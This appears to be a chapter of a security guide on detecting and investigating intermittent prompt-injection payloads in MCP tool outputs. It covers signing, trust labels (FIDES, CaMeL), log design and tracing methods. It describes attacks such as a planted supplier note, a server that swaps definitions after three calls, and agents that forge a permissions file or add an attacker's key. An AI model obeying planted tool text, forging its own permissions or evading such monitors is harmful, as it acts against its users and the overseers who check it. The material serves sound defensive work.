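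Developers have begun to monitor AI agents with running tests. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to several measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is, to detect ordinary failures rather than attacks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a change can come from the model, the users' requests or the tools, and that each observation may depend on earlier ones. An alarm therefore shows only that the alert rate has probably changed, so someone still has to read the flagged responses. The defender should also reset the baseline after a model update or a change to the scanner.

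Running tests also need enough data. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed two of them on 48 recorded AgentDojo streams of four tasks each. One test, tuned to detect a rise in bad outcomes from 5% to 50%, raised an alarm in 31 streams, after an average of 2.7 tasks, and raised none in the other 17. A more general test, which doesn't assume a particular size of increase, missed 23. During an agent's first few calls to a new tool, a defender can't rely on pooled alerts and has to limit what the agent can do.

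## Recording and verifying where tool outputs come from

An agent's permissions can depend on where its information came from. This can protect the agent even on its first call to a new tool, because nobody has to recognise a payload or wait for alerts to accumulate.

People use the word "provenance" for three things. A signature proves who sent a response and that nobody has changed it since. A source record shows who supplied each part of the response, such as the tool's operator or a supplier who typed a note. These two mainly provide evidence, but the third, a label, can stop a hijack. It marks data as trusted or untrusted and stays with the data as the agent copies or summarises it, so software can restrict what the agent does with the result.

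### How signing works

A server that signs its responses has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to clients. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes signing every MCP message, including tool outputs. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. The server writes the response in a standard form, because two programs can write the same data differently. Python writes the number 1.0 as "1.0", for example, and JavaScript writes it as "1".
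2. The server adds the time and a random value that it never uses again.
3. It calculates a hash of the result, the same kind of short code that serves as a fingerprint for a tool definition.
4. It uses its private key to calculate a signature from the hash, and sends this with the response.
5. The client recalculates the hash from the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
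6. The client rejects the response if it is too old or repeats a random value. Otherwise, an attacker could record a signed response and send it again later.

If anyone changes a character after step 4, the check fails, and nobody can produce a valid new signature without the private key. The client also needs a reliable way to verify whose public key it has. In Sharif's scheme, a trust authority vouches for each key, and a server that vouches for itself gets the lowest trust level, whatever level it claims.

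An encrypted web connection protects a response only between the two ends of that connection. If a company's tool traffic passes through a relay service, the relay can read and alter the text. A signature from the original server would reveal the alteration, even in a response saved months earlier.

Whether a signature exposes a payload depends on who added it:

| Who adds the payload | Signature check |
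|---|---|
| Someone who alters the response between server and client | Fails |
| The tool's operator | Passes |
| An intruder who can use the operator's private key | Passes |
| A supplier who types it into a record | Passes |

In the first case, signing works however rarely the payload appears, because every altered response fails the check. In the others, the signature is valid and the payload reaches the agent. Sharif acknowledges that a malicious operator can validly sign a poisoned tool definition, and such an operator can also sign a poisoned output. An honest operator can sign an accurate copy of a supplier's note that contains a payload. The signature then proves that the note came from the supplier-lookup tool, but it doesn't help the clerk detect the payload.

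A listing in the official MCP registry has a similar limit. Errico and colleagues explain that a publisher only has to prove control of a GitHub repository or web domain, and that nobody reviews the code or scans it for malware.

### ETDI's signed tool definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP in which a tool's provider signs the tool's definition (its name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions). The client checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. It then compares the definition with the approved one, as in fingerprinting, and asks for a new approval if the text or the version number has changed. If the text has changed but the version number has not, the client also logs this as tampering. If the server presents an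 older version than the approved one, the organisation's policy determines whether the client allows it, warns the user or blocks it.

Unlike a fingerprint alone, a signature shows who made a change. This could have exposed the counterfeit Postmark package, because its developer couldn't have produced Postmark's signature, but only if Postmark had signed its tools and clients had expected its key. The operator of the Deadbugz server could have signed both versions of its definitions, so the user would have received the same request to approve the second version as with a fingerprint.

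ETDI doesn't cover tool outputs. A tool definition can include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns, so that changing the contract requires a new version. But a supplier's note with a payload fits the same contract as an ordinary note. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that keeps its version number but starts uploading the user's financial documents. The operator could make that change without altering the contract.

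Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI is feasible, but they report no measurements of the delay it adds or the attacks it stops. They expect it to create extra key-management work for providers and more approval requests for users. Many providers and clients would also have to adopt ETDI for it to be useful.

### What MCP and recent proposals cover

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not yet provide signed outputs. Its *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes in the July 2026 revision, and none of them adds signatures to outputs or definitions. Servers are now supposed to identify themselves in each result, but a server can give any name.

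Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Sharif posted the first version in March 2026 and a revision in August. The draft has no official standing, and clients and servers that don't support it would still exchange unsigned messages. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for a gateway that intercepts tool calls, also includes message signing, along with response scanning and an audit log.

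Another proposal, SEP-1913, would let servers attach trust and sensitivity labels to their results. GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after finding gaps while using MCP in production, and Model Context Protocol (2026) listed it as a draft in March. According to a summary in the discussion of a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, a server could mark a result as private, sensitive or possibly malicious and record its origin. It could also mark each item in a list of search results separately.

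The operator of the supplier-lookup tool could use this to mark suppliers' notes as outside text, but a client shouldn't treat unmarked text as trusted, because a malicious operator could leave the marks off.

### Keeping a source record

For each supplier lookup, a client can record the time, the server, the fingerprint of the tool definition, the arguments and the complete response. If the operator reports who wrote each field, the record can also show that the price came from the operator's catalogue and the note from the supplier. Only the operator knows who wrote each field, so that part of the record is only as reliable as the operator.

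The record should continue after the response arrives. If the model summarises the note and uses the summary in an email, the record should link the note, the summary and the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as linking sources, transformations and sinks, which are the places where data has an effect. Errico and colleagues recommend such tracking because users often connect several servers with no record of how data moves between them. The July revision of MCP makes this somewhat easier by documenting a standard way to attach trace identifiers to messages, so different systems can match their log entries.

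Someone who controls a log can also change it. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes a signed receipt for each decision to allow or refuse a tool call. The receipt includes the tool's name, the decision and the time. To protect private data, it leaves out prompts and raw requests. A receipt could help prove that the software allowed a call, but an investigator can examine the payload only if someone saved the response separately.

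### Labels that restrict what an agent can do

Information-flow control is a long-established method in computer security in which software labels every piece of data and checks the labels before each action. In the simplest version, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. With ⊔ as the symbol for combining two labels:

T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U

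A summary based on the clerk's request and a supplier's note is therefore untrusted, even if the note contributed only one word.

A separate label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use these labels in two rules:

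- The agent can take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and all its arguments came from trusted data.
- The agent can send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The rule about readers limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it doesn't stop the hijack. The rule about trusted actions blocks the hijack, while still letting users share confidential data on purpose. An organisation can require either rule or both.

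These rules would make an ordinary agent almost useless. Once the model reads a supplier's note, its context and everything it writes afterwards are untrusted, so it could no longer send an email, even one the clerk had asked for. CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), one model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up that adds temporal logic to verify such systems, describes the rest of the design. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan and stores each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those sources and readers against the organisation's rules. A payload can make the second model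 extract a wrong value, but that model can't send instructions back to the first.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, plans one step at a time, so its plan can depend on what the tools return, unlike a CaMeL plan. It stores untrusted text in variables, which the planner can pass to other tools without reading them. If the planner needs information from a variable, it can send a question to an isolated model that has no tools. It can also read the variable directly, but this makes its context untrusted and restricts its later actions.

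Both systems enforce their rules outside the model, so they don't need access to its internal activations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL can therefore protect an agent that runs on a closed model. The defender must keep the labels somewhere the agent's tools can't write to, or an agent could forge them, as some agents did with the permissions file in the tests by Baig and colleagues.

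### One supplier lookup, step by step

Suppose the clerk's company uses FIDES, allows emails only if the decision to send them and all the arguments are trusted, and treats everything from the supplier-lookup tool as untrusted. The clerk again asks for a draft order for 500 steel bolts by Friday.

1. The planner reads the clerk's request, which is trusted, and calls the lookup tool.
2. The tool returns three records, and the second contains the instruction to email the supplier for a catalogue. The software labels all three records untrusted and shows the planner only the name of the variable that contains them.
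3. The planner asks the isolated model which record has the lowest price with delivery by Friday. The software restricts the answer to 1, 2, 3 or none.
4. The planner opens the answer and drafts an order from the chosen record. A draft has no effect outside the company, so the rules allow it to contain untrusted data.

The answer in step 3 is still untrusted, but a choice among four options carries only two bits of information, too little for an instruction. FIDES can record this limit in the label, and the company can let such answers influence even consequential actions. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their main tests because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

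Now suppose that the planner opens all three records instead and obeys the planted instruction. When it proposes the email, the software combines the labels of the decision, the recipient and the message:

U ⊔ U ⊔ U = U

The result is untrusted, so the software refuses the email or asks the clerk to approve it.

The software would also block an order that the clerk had asked the agent to send if the address came from the supplier's record. The company could make its own contact list a trusted source and let the agent take the address from there. This would also prevent a note with a false address from misdirecting orders.

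### Why the rule suits intermittent payloads

The software applies the same label to every response from the lookup tool, whether the payload appears in 2% of responses or 0.02%, only after a client's third call, or only for one customer. A content scanner with 60% recall would miss eight of the tool's 20 monthly hijacks. The rule blocks all 20 if every hijack requires an email and both the labels and the rule are correct.

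This also makes testing easier. A tester can plant a harmless instruction in one saved response and check that the software blocks the resulting email, without waiting for the tool to return a real payload. The test should cover everything the server can send, because an attacker can put the payload in any part the software doesn't label, such as an error message.

Tool definitions are a larger gap because the planner must read them to plan. Costa and colleagues assume tool descriptions are trustworthy and attackers control only the data tools retrieve. A definition that changed after approval, as in Deadbugz, would enter the planner's context as trusted text, so the defender still needs to fingerprint or sign definitions.

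### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and attackers who knew which tools the agent had. Without any rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the FIDES planner could open the hidden text and continue working. With the rules enforced, no attack succeeded against either agent.

That zero depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they couldn't wrongly trust a field that an attacker controlled. A company labelling its own data won't know which fields future attacks will use. The zero also leaves out three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo scored as successful, because the researchers read the cases and decided that they weren't real violations. One reason they give for such decisions is that the rules allowed the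 action, as with a Slack message that contained no link or confidential data.

The rules also prevented the agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
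| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across all 97 tasks, task completion fell from about 82% with no rules to 52% with FIDES. Some of this loss is unavoidable. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads, such as a file with payment instructions, and the rules can't distinguish a real bill from a planted one. Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as mixing up variables or opening untrusted data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

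Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison overstates the drawbacks of the rules. They say the fair comparison is with an agent that asks a person to approve every consequential action, as many real agents already do. They built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that tells the planner what the rules are so that it can account for them in its plans. The table shows their AgentDojo results with the o3-mini model.

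| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a call breaks the rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks succeeded 15% to 61% of the time against the ordinary agent, depending on the site and model, and never against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do. All these results for FIDES and PRUDENTIA come from benchmarks, not from companies using the systems.

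### Approvals, labelling and remaining harm

The AgentDojo results with approvals assume that people would reject every malicious request, which is doubtful when payloads are intermittent. Suppose 1,000 of the supplier-lookup tool's 10,000 monthly sessions trigger an approval request for a legitimate email based on the tool's output, and each of the 20 hijacks also triggers a request. Only 20 of 1,020 requests, or about 2%, would be attacks. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of approval requests, which suggests that many of those 20 would get through.

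PRUDENTIA can reduce the number of approval requests by asking the user to endorse a piece of text instead of each action. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. However, if the user misses a payload in the email, the agent can act on it without further checks. An endorsement should therefore cover only the text the user has read. If someone endorses the whole supplier-lookup tool after 50 clean responses, the agent will treat the next payload as trusted data.

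Someone also has to decide how to label each source. Costa and colleagues wrote software wrappers that label tool outputs, with some wrappers made for particular tools and others for many. They point out that an email's sender address can be trustworthy even when the body is not, provided the mail server has authenticated the address. For a third-party MCP server, it is simplest to mark the whole output as untrusted. This leaves no field wrongly trusted, but it blocks more legitimate actions.

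The rules don't prevent harm from actions they allow. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's replies to the user as harmless, so a payload can still make the agent recommend a bad hotel or leave something out of a summary. In the clerk's case, the planted note could lead the isolated model to answer "2" even though the first supplier is cheaper. The agent would then draft a correctly formatted order to the wrong supplier without breaking a rule. The company could reduce this risk by having ordinary software copy all three prices and delivery times from the tool's response and display them beside the draft.

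## Investigating an alert when the payload does not return

An investigator who calls the tool again after an alert will probably get a clean response. If the payload appears at random in 2% of responses, ten repeat calls will all be clean 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Suppose the investigator thought beforehand that there was an even chance that the tool was returning payloads at this rate. Ten clean responses barely change that:

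0.5 × 0.82 / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 45%

With other triggers, such as a call counter, repeat calls may provide no information, so the investigator has to work mainly from what the client saved at the time of the original call.

### What to save in advance

Errico and colleagues recommend logging the user, time, session, prompt and any available reasoning for each action, along with the tool's name, arguments, server, complete response and the data sources involved. Investigating an intermittent payload requires a few more details, because each trigger leaves different evidence.

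| What to save | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact response, including hidden characters and error messages | To replay it and search for similar text |
| The tool definitions and prompts in force | The payload may be there instead of in the response |
| The time | To recognise a date trigger |
| The client version, account and network address | To recognise cloaking |
| The number of earlier calls, in this session and since the client first connected | To recognise a call counter |
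| The query and the identifiers of the records returned | To find a poisoned record |
| The model version and everything in its context | To replay the step accurately |
| The agent's later actions, including anything it saved to memory | To find the harm |

The agent's memory matters because it may save the payload in its own notes and take the harmful action in a later session, when the tool outputs could all be clean.

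Errico and colleagues warn that if a whole organisation uses one access token for a server, the logs record every action under the same identity. The investigator then can't tell which employees' agents received the payload.

Many agents' logs leave out the step that let the payload in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in which GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research reports, produced a report containing false information. The log narrowed the cause to a poisoned document collection but didn't record which function call had loaded the document. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside text. The log ruled out only 377 of them, and checking the rest by hand would have taken hours.

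Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin that groups these calls by the kind of source they read, so an analyst can limit a query to calls that read stored documents. It found the right call in all eight incidents they tested across five applications. Origin works only if the program's code fixes the order of steps, so it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses the next tool. For those agents, the log has to be complete from the start.

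### Storage and privacy

Storing the responses from a tool like supplier lookup is cheap. If a response averages five kilobytes, a month's 10,000 responses take up 50 megabytes. The bigger problem is privacy, because the log will contain employees' requests, customers' details and perhaps passwords, and anyone who breaks into it gets all of them.

Errico and colleagues recommend storing only redacted versions of personal data and secrets. This protects people, but it can also remove evidence. For example, if the software replaces every email address with a placeholder, the investigator can no longer search for the attacker's address or replay the response accurately. One compromise is to keep the original responses encrypted for a limited time, accessible only to investigators, and to keep redacted copies for longer.

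The defender should keep the original text for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. A detector may raise an alert within days, but a supplier's complaint about a strange email could take two months to arrive. After deleting the text, the defender can still keep its fingerprint, along with the time and caller. If someone later finds a copy of the payload, the defender can use its fingerprint to find every session that received exactly the same text, but not those that received a reworded version.

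Errico and colleagues also recommend making logs tamper-evident. One method is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new entry, so that deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could rebuild the chain, so the defender should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

### The investigation, in order

Errico and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the main AI governance standards had no specific controls for monitoring agents' tool calls, and that ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft. Fogel gives advice for organisations exposed to Deadbugz, the campaign whose server changed its definitions after three calls. The procedure below combines that advice with steps for payloads that don't return.

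1. **Suspend the source.** Block the tool for every agent, and pause any session that has already received the suspicious response. The response stays in the model's context, so the agent could still obey it after the tool is gone. Search other machines and configuration files for the same server.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Fogel advises doing this before any cleanup, since removing a server can also remove its records. Turn off automatic deletion. If the server runs locally, save a copy of its code and memory before stopping it, because a call counter may exist only in memory.
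3. **Replay the saved response.** Give it to the same model in an isolated environment, with the same context and with imitation tools that record calls without carrying them out. Then repeat the test with the suspicious passage replaced by harmless text of similar length. If the agent obeys the payload 10% of the time, ten replays will show nothing 35% of the time, so 30 of each version is a better start.
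4. **Search past responses.** Look first for identical text, then for distinctive phrases and for the address or account the payload names. An attacker can easily reword an instruction but usually needs the stolen data or money to reach a particular place. Search the agents' outgoing messages for the same address.
5. **Vary one suspected trigger at a time.** Start by reproducing the original call as closely as possible, including the account, client, query and number of earlier calls. If the payload returns, change one detail and try again. If it never returns, the saved response is still valid evidence.
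6. **List the exposed sessions.** Include those in which the agent seems to have ignored the payload, and read what each agent did afterwards. For Deadbugz, Fogel recommends checking when the client refreshed its tool definitions and what the agent did after the third call. List sessions with missing responses separately, as possibly exposed.
7. **Change credentials where the logs support it.** If an agent opened a file of access keys and then contacted an outside address, replace those keys. Fogel advises investigating access to credentials only where there is local evidence for it. Replacing a token that a whole company shares means updating every user's configuration, so doing it after every alert would be expensive.

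The agent may also have given the attacker new access. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that downloads a software release from a page containing a payload. The agent adds the attacker's key to the user's GitHub account, continues with the user's task, and later clears its own working memory. If clearing the memory triggers the alert, an investigator who looks only at that step will leave the attacker's key in place.

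### Tracing an action to the passage that caused it

In the supplier-lookup case, an analyst can read all three records in a minute. An agent that has read 18,000 words before acting is much harder to investigate, but several tools can narrow the search.

Asking a model which passage was responsible is fast but unreliable, because the payload can influence its answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o cite the passages behind another model's false answers. On three sets of questions, GPT-4o found 78% to 88% of the passages planted with false facts, but only 37% to 55% when "Do not cite this passage" was added to each one.

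A more reliable approach is to change the context and measure how the model's behaviour changes. If *O* is the output under investigation and *T* is the context, the simplest removal test gives passage *Tᵢ* the score

*sᵢ* = P(*O* given *T*) − P(*O* given *T* without *Tᵢ*)

A large drop after removing a passage suggests that the passage mattered. But if the context contains two copies of the payload, removing either one has little effect, because the other still works. The reverse test, giving the model each passage alone, handles copies well but fails if the attacker splits the payload between two records and neither half works without the other.

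TracLLM deals with both problems by testing groups of passages in different combinations. It divides the context into about ten groups, keeps the five that contribute most to the output, splits each of those in half, and repeats until five single passages remain.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each piece of input influences each piece of output. It averages only the five highest weights in each passage, since most of the others are noise. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of passages, because several copies of a payload would otherwise split the model's attention.

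*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for planted text without using information about what the agent did. It cuts a flagged tool output into short segments and finds the shortest run of segments, starting from the first, that a detector still flags. It marks the last segment of that run as planted, removes it and searches again. A small language model then checks whether nearby segments fit the rest of the text.

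| Method | Share of flagged text that was planted | Share of planted text found | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21% | 13–18% | 182–464 s |
| Testing each passage alone | 94–98% | 77–83% | 4–5 s |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 359–645 s |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 s |
| PromptLocate | 86–98% | 73–96% | about 11 s |

The first four methods searched the same long documents, each containing five copies of an injected instruction. PromptLocate searched AgentDojo tool outputs, and its scores count words instead of 100-word passages, so they aren't directly comparable with the other four methods' scores.

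Testing each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, so it's a sensible first attempt. TracLLM did better in harder cases. When two passages had to work together, it found 95% of the planted text, compared with 14% for the simpler test. With only one copy of the payload, it found 93%, compared with 84%. Only 24% of the passages it flagged in the single-copy test were planted, because it always returns five, but an investigator can easily read that many.

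AttnTrace and TracLLM need access to a model's internal calculations in their standard forms, but the investigator can use a different model from the one that was attacked. Wang, Geng and colleagues used the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to trace false answers from GPT-5. Removing the passages it identified reduced the attack success rate from 60% to zero. Most of these tests involved answering questions, and the agent tests used a medical-records agent with poisoned memory, so accuracy may differ for tool outputs.

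PromptLocate has been tested on tool outputs in AgentDojo against a single style of attack. Removing the text it found cut the attack success rate from 92% to 5% in the Slack environment and from 65% to zero in banking. Another test, closer to the supplier-lookup case, split a payload across three of a product's ten customer reviews. PromptLocate missed 2% to 4% of the poisoned reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the others. It would probably miss a false address with no instruction attached, because its detector looks for instructions.

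None of these methods proves that a passage was malicious. A removal test may identify the supplier's email address as a cause, because the agent can't email the supplier without it. Yao and colleagues criticize removal tests in general because legitimate content can also affect a harmful action. PromptLocate, by contrast, can find planted text that the agent ignored. The replays in step 3 help with both problems if someone also reads the passage.

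AgentTracer reconstructs the whole chain of harmful calls. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each call to the text that prompted it, marks calls outside the user's request, and follows them back from the suspicious action. Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks with 9,000 ordinary tool calls, and 94% of the time AgentTracer identified the call that brought in the payload. AgentTracer needs the agent's reasoning, which some model providers don't release in full. It also looks back only as far as the user's latest request before the suspicious action, so it could miss a payload the agent read during an earlier request.

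### One alert, from start to verdict

Suppose a monitor flags the email in which the clerk's agent asked a supplier for a catalogue. An analyst opens the alert three days later, repeats the search for steel bolts ten times and gets ten clean responses.

The analyst blocks the tool, preserves the logs and finds the instruction in the second supplier's notes in the saved response. The agent tries to send the email in 9 of 30 replays in an isolated environment, and in none of 30 more replays where an ordinary note replaces the planted one. If the note had no effect, the chance that all nine attempts would fall in the first group would be about one in a thousand. The analyst therefore treats the alert as a real hijack. If the agent had tried to send the email equally often in both groups, the analyst would have looked for another cause, such as an earlier tool output or the clerk's own request.

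A search of the past month's 10,000 responses finds the same instruction in 200 of them, always in the same supplier's record. That record appears in 260 responses. It did not contain the instruction in any of the 35 from the first four days, contained it in all 200 from the next 23, and did not contain it in any of the 25 from the last three. Every account and client received the same version at any given time.

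The analyst now has to decide whether an honest tool passed on a poisoned record or the operator added the payload.

| Evidence | Honest tool, poisoned record | Malicious operator |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the payload | Text that one outsider could edit | Possibly unrelated records, error messages or definitions |
| Two callers request the record at the same time | Both get the same text | One may get a clean version |
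| The supplier's own copy of the record | Contains the payload | Doesn't contain it |
| Why repeat calls are clean | Someone edited the record, or the search no longer returns it | The repeat calls don't meet the trigger condition |

The unbroken run of 200 suggests that someone edited the record twice. A payload added at random would have left clean and poisoned copies mixed together. But the tool's operator could produce the same pattern by adding the payload to one record only between two chosen dates, and could also forge the record's edit history. The analyst therefore asks the supplier, who confirms that its sales staff added the note and later removed it. The analyst concludes that the tool was not malicious and passed on a record that was already poisoned.

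The exposed sessions are the 200 that received the note, and the logs show that 20 of those agents sent the email. None of them opened a private file or an access key, so the company doesn't need to change any credentials. It can start using the tool again once its software hides the notes field from the agent.

If the evidence had pointed to the operator, the company's response would have to cover all 10,000 sessions. The operator would have received every query and any access token sent with it, even when the agent ignored the payload. The damage could be worse if the server ran on the company's own machines. Errico and colleagues note that such servers usually run with the user's full permissions and can read files without the agent's help. The company would then remove the server, replace every credential it could have reached, and search those machines for other changes. It would do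 the same if an intruder had taken over an honest operator's systems, because it couldn't tell the two cases apart from the tool's responses alone.
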